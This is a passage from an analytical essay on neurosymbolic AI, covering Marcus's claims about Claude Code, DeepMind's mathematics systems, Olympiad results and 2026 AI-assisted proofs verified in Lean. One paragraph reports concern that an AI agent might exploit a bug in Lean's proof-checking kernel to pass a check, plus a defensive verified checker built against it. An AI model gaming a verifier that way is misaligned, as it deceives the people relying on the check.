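Marcus uses the term much more broadly. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he claims AlphaFold, AlphaProof and OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which runs Python, are neurosymbolic. He says calling code means "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work". His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands.

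Marcus bases his argument on leaked source code. A file called print.ts contains what he describes as a 3,167-line kernel, with 486 branch points and conditions nested up to 12 deep. In his view, Anthropic wrote these if-then rules because it couldn't trust a language model to match patterns reliably. He concludes that Claude Code is better because of its neurosymbolic design, not scaling, and that this vindicates what he has argued for 25 years.

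A definition this wide makes Marcus's thesis true of almost any software. In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he says that all of the world's software relies on the symbolic tradition. Even a basic chatbot needs ordinary code to split text into tokens and pick the next one. A reader who agreed with his post about Claude Code recalled that OpenAI had used simple text matching to flag problems in GPT-3's output. If text matching is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, developers have been building such systems since at least GPT-3, and the label can't explain why Claude Code is so much better than earlier products.

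The number of branches in print.ts is weak evidence too, because any large program has many if-then rules, including ones that decide how to display an error message. We would need to know which rules improve the code that the model writes.

Marcus has a good reply to the claim that language models have solved a problem on their own. If a model used a calculator or a proof checker, we should say so, because the result doesn't show what the model can do without it. Belle and Marcus are more careful about tools than Marcus is in the post. They leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

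### What happens when the symbolic part is removed

Asking what a system's symbolic part does is more useful than asking whether the system counts as a hybrid. This means finding out whether the symbolic part is used in training, in producing answers, or only in checking them, and what the system loses without it.

| System | Symbolic part | Where it is used | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
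| AlphaGo | Tree search | Answering, and also training from AlphaGo Zero onwards | About 2,130 Elo points, if AlphaGo Zero plays without search |
| AlphaFold 2 | Search for related sequences | Training and answering | 6.1 GDT points without two large databases |
| AlphaFold 2 | Physical relaxation | Correcting the finished answer | No accuracy, but some impossible details remain |
| AlphaProof | Lean | Training, answering and checking | The training reward and the guarantee that proofs are valid |
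| Language model with a code interpreter | Interpreter | Answering, and often training | Little when writing a letter, a lot in long exact calculations |

AlphaGo and AlphaProof are hybrids in a strong sense, because their symbolic parts help produce both the training signal and the answers. AlphaFold is a much weaker example. Its program for finding related sequences follows fixed rules, but removing the databases it searches mostly deprives the network of data. Its explicit physics component does not improve accuracy.

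Lawsen's test with the Tower of Hanoi suggests that the interpreter can make a large difference. But the interpreter only runs a program the model wrote, so the method for solving the puzzle comes from the model, whereas a symbolic planner has its own method for finding a sequence of moves. This seems a good reason to treat an interpreter differently from a planner or a SAT solver, at least when deciding how much of the reasoning the language model did.

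The test has limits. A system may depend on a part only because its developers trained it that way. Deleting AlphaFold 2's rigid bodies would break it, yet AlphaFold 3 works well without them. The loss also depends on what replaces the part. If Anthropic deleted all the ordinary code from Claude Code, the model couldn't open a file, but that would be true of any program that connects a model to a computer. A fairer comparison, which Marcus doesn't report, would put the same model in a very short program that only passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Marcus would have strong evidence that Anthropic's rules matter if the model then wrote much worse code, but most of the credit would belong to the model if it did almost as well.

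## Systems that pair a neural network with a symbolic checker

Between 2023 and 2025, Google DeepMind built several mathematics systems that almost anyone would call hybrids. In each, a neural network proposes an idea, and a program with exact rules checks it or works out what follows from it. The first solved problems that no language model could solve alone. General language models have since caught up on school mathematics competitions, so we can now ask how much they still need a checker.

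### AlphaGeometry

Many proofs in geometry depend on adding something the problem does not mention. Suppose triangle ABC has two equal sides, AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If we add the midpoint D of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the two angles must be equal. Thinking to add D takes some imagination, but the rest of the proof is routine.

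AlphaGeometry divides the work in the same way, as Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*:

1. A symbolic engine applies geometric rules and simple algebra until it reaches the conclusion or can't deduce anything new.
2. If the engine gets stuck, a language model reads the problem and suggests one new point.
3. The engine adds the point to the diagram and starts deducing again.

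The engine uses algebra to handle long chains of equal angles and lengths. For example, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so the engine derives b = d.

The language model had only 151 million parameters and was trained without human proofs. The researchers generated random diagrams, and the engine deduced everything it could about each one. Software then traced every fact back to the points and assumptions it depended on. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs used points that the theorem's statement did not need, like D above, and the model learned to suggest those points.

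On 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine alone solved 14, and the full system solved 25. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs, and 15 when it suggested points to the engine. On these problems, a small model trained on the engine's proofs was therefore much more useful than a large one trained on human text.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe the next version in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in a set covering all the Olympiad's geometry from 2000 to 2024, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 41. Its symbolic engine alone solved 16. The new engine was over 300 times faster than the old one, and the system ran several searches at once, which shared the facts they had proved. The system's geometric language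 could not express six of the eight unsolved problems.

AlphaGeometry needed varied suggestions from its language model. When the model suggested only the most likely point, with no tree search, it helped to solve two of the 26 problems that the engine could not solve alone. With 32 suggestions at a temperature of 1, it helped to solve nine. A low temperature made the chess networks stronger because it removed their blunders, but AlphaGeometry's engine can discard useless points, so the model can safely suggest unusual ones.

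A Gemini model pretrained on human mathematical text did about as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch, although the two suggested somewhat different points and worked well when combined.

Later work suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's performance comes from its symbolic engine. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) solved 25 of the original 30 problems by adding random points, without a neural network. They solved 28 by favouring points with special properties, such as points where several lines or circles meet. Their engine was about 20 times faster than the original AlphaGeometry's, so they could try many more points. Another purely symbolic system had already matched a silver medallist on these problems, according to *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*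 (2024).

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 on these 30 problems does not show that its language model produced ideas that simple rules could not. A trained network may matter more on harder problems, since these are fairly easy for the Olympiad, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. Duan and colleagues also report that one of the 25 proofs is wrong.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean, which covers far more of mathematics than a geometry engine. People usually build a Lean proof from tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. To prove that for any whole number n there is a larger prime, one tactic can introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This step is much like adding D to the triangle, and it leaves us to show that p is prime and larger than n.

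*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system learned. A network with 3 billion parameters first trained on code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then practised on its own, which required far more problems than people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem in many ways, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

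In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got only 60% right. AlphaProof could still practise on the mistranslated problems by trying to prove or disprove them, so the errors mattered less than one might expect.

To prove or disprove a statement, AlphaProof runs a tree search much like AlphaGo's, with tactics instead of moves. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Lean carries out each tactic, rejects invalid ones and returns what is left to prove. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, every part needs a proof, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest. AlphaProof then discards its failed attempts and trains the network to imitate the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. This improves the network's suggestions for the next search, as in AlphaZero's training loop.

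This training seems to have done more than sharpen existing abilities. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not match this even with vastly more search. If training had only made existing solutions easier to find, a long enough search with an early network should have found them too. No search is unlimited, so this doesn't settle the dispute that Yue and colleagues started, but it is good evidence against their conclusion, and it comes from a much larger training run than theirs.

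For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, and AlphaProof practises on them along with the original. An inequality about n numbers, for example, might become the same inequality for two numbers, a more general statement, or a smaller result that could help with the proof. Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on past Olympiad problems outside geometry and on problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. A TPU is Google's own AI chip:

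| Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practice helped, but 50 TPU-days is a hundred times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours. Without a test of plain search with the same amount of computation, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the variants.

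At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each problem it solved, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

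Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand because the automatic translator was not reliable enough. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) welcomed AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as hybrids but called translating the problems by hand a kind of cheat. He argued that language models cannot check their own work and that human-level general AI requires neurosymbolic methods. The Olympiad result fitted his argument well in 2024, when no language model could come close to matching it alone.

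### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A checker can also score a candidate solution instead of only accepting or rejecting it. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* in 2023, uses such scores to improve computer programs. The researchers write most of a program and leave one function for a language model to fill in. An evaluator runs each version and scores the result. The system stores the best versions and shows some of them to the model, which tries to write a better one. This can continue for millions of attempts without changing the model's parameters.

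FunSearch's best-known discovery can be explained with the card game Set. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio, and the largest possible has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest previously known cap set had 496. FunSearch found one with 512, about 3% more.

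No computer could try all 2⁶⁵⁶¹ collections, but checking one is easy. Any two cards determine the third that would complete a set, so for a collection of 512 cards the evaluator only has to examine 130,816 pairs. People wrote the part of the program that went through the cards in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a set, and the model wrote the function that assigned the priorities.

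AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can edit whole programs of hundreds of lines. It uses stronger Gemini models and needs thousands of attempts rather than millions. It discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. For complex numbers, the best method that also worked on larger matrices had taken 49 since Volker Strassen published the technique behind it in 1969.

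Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of only 2%, but a program can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and save 2% at each level. A matrix with 1,024 rows has five levels, so the number of multiplications falls by about 10%.

Both discoveries count against the idea that a model trained on human text can produce only what people already know. Nobody had written down the 512-card cap set before FunSearch found it, using a model with no extra training for the task. But the model could not, on its own, have picked out the program that generated the set. The evaluator selected that program from a huge number of worse ones, and people had chosen the problem and decided what to measure.

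### Olympiad medals without a proof checker

In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, as Chen (2026) recalls in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That was exactly enough for gold. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without a proof checker. They solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem.

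The change was rapid. In February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of their 50 geometry problems. When they asked AlphaGeometry 2's own language models to write whole proofs, most of the steps were valid, but the models never completed a proof without the symbolic engine. The researchers thought language models might eventually manage alone, but expected symbolic tools to remain essential until models were faster and stopped making things up.

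The gold medals are strong evidence against Marcus's claim that language models cannot check their own work, because the models could not have found five correct proofs without abandoning many approaches that failed. The medals are much weaker evidence on whether a developer can *train* such a model without symbolic checkers. Google DeepMind said it had used reinforcement learning and theorem-proving data, and neither company has published enough detail to show where the rewards came from.

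The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, both announced full marks at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the organizers for grading. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organizers graded both companies' solutions. However, the scores come from the companies' announcements, and neither report includes confirmation from the organizers. The official scoreboard covers the 666 human contestants, 7 of whom got full marks.

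Deedy Das, an investor, separately reported full marks for four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Claude graded the answers. This is the weakest of the 2026 claims because a language model can overlook a gap in a proof, and because Anthropic, which makes Claude, also made one of the four systems.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
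|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | The organizers, who confirmed the score |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42, claimed | The organizers, according to Jurnalul |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42, claimed | The organizers, according to the company |
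| 2026 | Four systems tested by Das | 42, claimed | AI agents, according to Jurnalul |

It is also unclear whether Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems used a proof checker while they worked, so the 2025 results are better evidence of what a language model can do without one, even though those scores are lower.

### What the checkers supplied

The symbolic programs in these systems helped with training, guided the search for an answer, and provided some assurance that the answer was correct. How much they did of each varied:

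| System | Training | Search | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | The engine produced all the example proofs | The engine worked out what followed from each new point | The proof is correct if the engine's rules and code are |
| AlphaProof | The network learned from proofs that Lean accepted | Lean showed what was left to prove after each tactic | The proof is correct for the problem as written in Lean |
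| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | None, since the model did not change | Scores determined which programs the model built on | The result is as good as its score if the evaluator measures the right thing |

Language models can now solve Olympiad problems without a symbolic checker guiding them. AlphaProof used Lean to check every tactic, while the 2025 models explored and rejected approaches in their own written working. The 2025 models also finished in hours, compared with days for AlphaProof, although their developers have not said how much computation they ran in parallel.

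This does not carry over to problems like the cap set. A model can't reliably tell whether a program will produce 512 cards or 496 without running it. A current language model could write the evaluator and run it through a code interpreter, which would save people some work, but an ordinary program would still do the measuring.

It is less clear whether language models need checkers during training. Developers also train general models with verifiable rewards, so practice checked by software may explain some of those models' ability to write sound proofs.

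Language models do not yet provide the assurance that a proof checker does. A few experts can read six Olympiad solutions closely, but errors matter more when new results build on old ones. If each proof has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake and a theorem depends on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are sound is about 36%. Checking the proofs in Lean removes nearly all of that risk, provided each formal statement means what its author intended.

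## Open mathematical problems solved with language models in 2026

Open problems test whether a model can go beyond its human sources more directly than Olympiad problems do. People already know the solutions to Olympiad problems, so a model could get a perfect score even if imitation limited it to the level of the best mathematicians. A model that proves something nobody had proved has gone beyond its sources in at least one respect. Between May and November 2026, AI companies and their staff announced hundreds of such proofs.

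### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid of points with spacing 1 has 180 such pairs. A cleverer choice of spacing gives more, but as n grows the number of pairs still rises only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. If u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture says that for every ε > 0

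u(n) ≤ n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. To disprove it, somebody has to find a fixed δ > 0 and ever larger arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs.

OpenAI announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous open problem. A disproof has to cover infinitely many arrangements, so a program could not confirm it just by counting pairs, whereas FunSearch's evaluator program could confirm cap sets.

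Timothy Gowers, who had helped to grade AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, said that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. He still thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. The model's use of human mathematics resembles what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, in which a model combines what different people knew to answer a question that none of them could.

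### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main Navier–Stokes equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

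Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, published proofs in September that a smooth outside force can make solutions to some fluid equations blow up. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a forced version of Navier–Stokes, meaning one with a nonzero outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The official statement of the prize problem lets a proof of blowup use a suitable smooth force, so a forced result can answer it. But a result without a force is stronger, because the blowup must come from the fluid's own motion.

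Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, described Lean's role in these announcements as a kind of time-stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before they have written a readable account. Buckmaster held back one result because he did not yet have a Lean verification of it.

A valid Lean file does not guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in an October paper, summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. When a model translates an argument into Lean, it may repair a faulty step or use a different argument. The theorem in the Lean file can then be true even if the written proof has a gap, and a reader who wants to understand the result may be studying a different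 proof from the one Lean checked.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result that involves no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote the same day about both this result and a claimed blowup proof for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Torres reports that Tao described the Euler proof as readable and the Navier–Stokes proof as readable but incomplete, so the stronger result was still a claim.

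### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers. The Next Web reports 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 results. Most likely, each result came with nearly two manuscripts on average, and 706 is another count of manuscripts. If so, 377 is the better figure for how many questions the model settled.

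The papers came from the unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim, according to The Next Web. Torres, citing Quanta, reports that most of the results needed only a single prompt, so people did little to steer the model. To judge its reliability, we would also need to know how many problems it attempted. The 377 results would be a success rate of 75% if it tried 500 problems, but under 4% if it tried 10,000. The results would be new either way, but mathematicians could rely on the model to solve a problem of their choice only at the higher rate.

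The best-known of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function. For any complex number s with a real part above 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to other values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, whose real parts all lie between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that these all have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI claimed to have proved, says only that their real parts stay below some fixed number smaller than 1.

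The zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes. If none has a real part above θ, the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is at most about x^θ, leaving aside smaller factors. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If θ were 0.9, the error could be around 10⁹⁰, while the full Riemann Hypothesis would reduce it to around 10⁵⁰. The weaker result is still very useful because, as Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta, "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH".

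The proof required no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected that one would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that people had toyed with many of its ingredients but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together" the whole, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports.

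The quasi-Riemann proof bears on how far a system can get with existing text. It suggests that experts had underestimated how many important theorems could be proved with ideas already in print. Silver and Sutton had written that new theorems lie beyond what human data can capture.

Experts have studied this proof closely, but not most of the others. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that OpenAI supplied and checking that they were internally consistent. This check does not establish that each formal statement matches the paper's claim. According to Torres, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, said on 12 November that nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the October results. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

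### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge claimed in a four-page note on his website to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. He also claimed to have proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same statement about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. He did not say in the announcement which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

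Alpöge credits both himself and Claude with a large part of the work. thezvi, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes much of the note. Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two very different ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics therefore seems to have contributed to Claude's result within six weeks.

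The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers and the task is to limit the number of points, N, on a curve. The trick is to build a function that has at most d zeros and is zero at least m times over at each point. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice over at x = 3. The zeros at the points then number at least mN, which cannot exceed d, so

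N ≤ d/m

For d = 10,000, this shows only that there are at most 10,000 points when m = 1, but at most 100 when m = 100.

Mathematicians detect repeated zeros, known as multiplicity, by differentiating. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3. Nobody can differentiate whole numbers in the same way, so the argument did not carry over to the original hypothesis. Alpöge says the new proof replaces multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The proof has to estimate a sum over the powers of primes up to some number X, and he credits Claude with the idea of making the chain √X lifts long, which is 1,000 lifts when X is 1,000,000.

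Alpöge's account is the only evidence of who contributed what, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of those parts from a machine-written summary, and it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times. One expert told Quanta that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

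### How mathematicians checked the proof

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. Mathematicians and programmers answered all four for this proof within about a day, and on 21 November they reported the results in a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed the statement.

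| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean the Riemann Hypothesis? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's definition and found a match |
| Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

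The last question became more pressing during 2026. Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every step of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such kernels, and that people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless asked. He responded with con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

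*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes one set of checks. The code has 175,187 files. Its main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption that would make the task easier. The checker Con-leche accepted about 1.5 million declarations (definitions and theorems) in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Another checker stopped on five files because they exceeded its default step limit, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

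The Lean and Mathlib communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof. This is justified, since the proof could be wrong only if several separately written programs shared the same mistake. The Clay Institute awards the prize only after a solution has been out in a qualifying publication for at least two years and has won general acceptance.

The argument requires far less than the 250,000 pages that many reports gave as the proof's length. That was the length of a machine-written draft, which Alpöge himself considered unreadable. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version too.

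Even the short version does not explain the proof to a human reader. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, but does not prove any of the thirteen outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those parts.

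### Masullo's draft

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on his own proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for almost twelve years, without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft hours after Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to a news report reposted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Within about eight hours, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems in the draft with AI models.

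If Masullo can repair the draft, people will have proved the same theorem by a different method at almost the same time. This would not diminish Claude's contribution to the other proof, but the hypothesis would no longer be an example of a result that had been proved only with an AI system's help.

### Marcus, Yudkowsky, Aaronson and Tao

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but thinks current AI could not have achieved it alone. He argues that it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, as well as Lean and Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics written by hundreds or thousands of people. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he sees as a triumph of special-purpose brute force that led to little else.

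Others agree that the guidance mattered. Quanta writes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the human partner's expertise, and the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz likened the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But nobody has reported how Claude does on the same problem without guidance, so Marcus's claim that it would fail is a guess. Most of the results in the October release came from a single prompt, which is also evidence against a general need for such guidance.

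Marcus's point about symbolic tools is stronger. Without Lean, nobody could have confirmed a proof of this size in a day, or perhaps at all. Mathlib also contributed a great deal. Stating the main theorems alone draws on 51,692 declarations, according to Sutherland's log. It is less clear whether Lean also helped Claude find the proof. Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which could mean that they used Lean to correct mistakes along the way or that they translated a finished argument into Lean at the end. If they used it along the way, Lean was part of the reasoning, as it was in AlphaProof, rather than mainly a way to check the finished proof.

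The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. IBM's engineers programmed Deep Blue's search method, whereas nobody programmed Claude, a general language model, to chain theta lifts. Marcus also says he has heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. Two days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether there were any, and Alpöge claims several in his note.

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the result as a warning. He said for decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well below weapons grade but made by a process that might soon reach it. He thought the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

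Sceptics and believers alike had picked out this problem years earlier, so it is much harder to argue that the problem just happened to suit AI. As thezvi points out, the earlier successes on famous problems could be explained that way, since some of the hundreds of open problems were bound to be easier than they looked. The result does not show that the methods will work outside mathematics, which is what Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree about most.

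The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is. Torres reports him saying that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that it would take years to extract the ideas. Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last. In a lecture that summer, he had argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about explaining it well.

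De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. This is a serious complaint for mathematics as a human activity, but it matters less for the imitation ceiling. A system that reliably proved theorems nobody else could prove would have surpassed mathematicians at something important, even if it explained them badly. Yates (2026) takes roughly this view in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* and expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in mathematics.

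### Which claims about a ceiling survive

The results refute the broadest version of the claim, that a system that starts by learning from human text can never produce knowledge people lack. The unit distance result was already a counterexample, and the quasi-Riemann proof is a better one because specialists have examined it and found an argument they had missed. Such problems were considered hard. In October Tao had suggested that humans and AI might solve the Riemann Hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and a week before the announcement forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

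These results are also evidence against Sutton's June 2026 statement that generative AI cannot make real discoveries, but not against his earlier position, which made an exception for mathematics.

These proofs don't refute the claim that there is a limit to what imitation alone can achieve, because OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and their agents can use tools and run for a long time. Nothing published about the proofs shows whether a base model would assign Claude's idea about √X a reasonable probability or almost none.

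The proofs therefore also leave open the dispute over reinforcement learning. But if Yue and colleagues are right that it mostly brings out what pretraining supplied, then the limit set by pretraining is above the human level, at least in mathematics, because it allows a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

People who think language models need symbolic components can fairly count the Riemann proof as a success for a hybrid, since a neural network, a mathematician and a proof checker all contributed to it. They have a weaker claim to the October results, because some of those papers came without a Lean proof and experts assessed the quasi-Riemann argument by reading it. The models still seem to need Lean mostly to confirm that their proofs are correct, which becomes more important as the proofs grow longer.

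It is not yet known whether any model has achieved skill discovery rather than a very powerful recombination of known ideas. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof contains new connections. On a first look, the full proof draws on much of modern number theory, which also suggests connections, but its chain of √X theta lifts may turn out to be a new type of mathematics. Number theorists will be able to judge that once someone writes out the parts that exist only in Lean.

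## Whether superhuman results extend beyond checkable tasks

Proof checkers and test suites can check a model's work in mathematics and programming. But a superintelligence would also have to outdo the best people at treating patients and deciding what to research, and nobody can write a program that measures how well those tasks are done.

### Rewards without a checker

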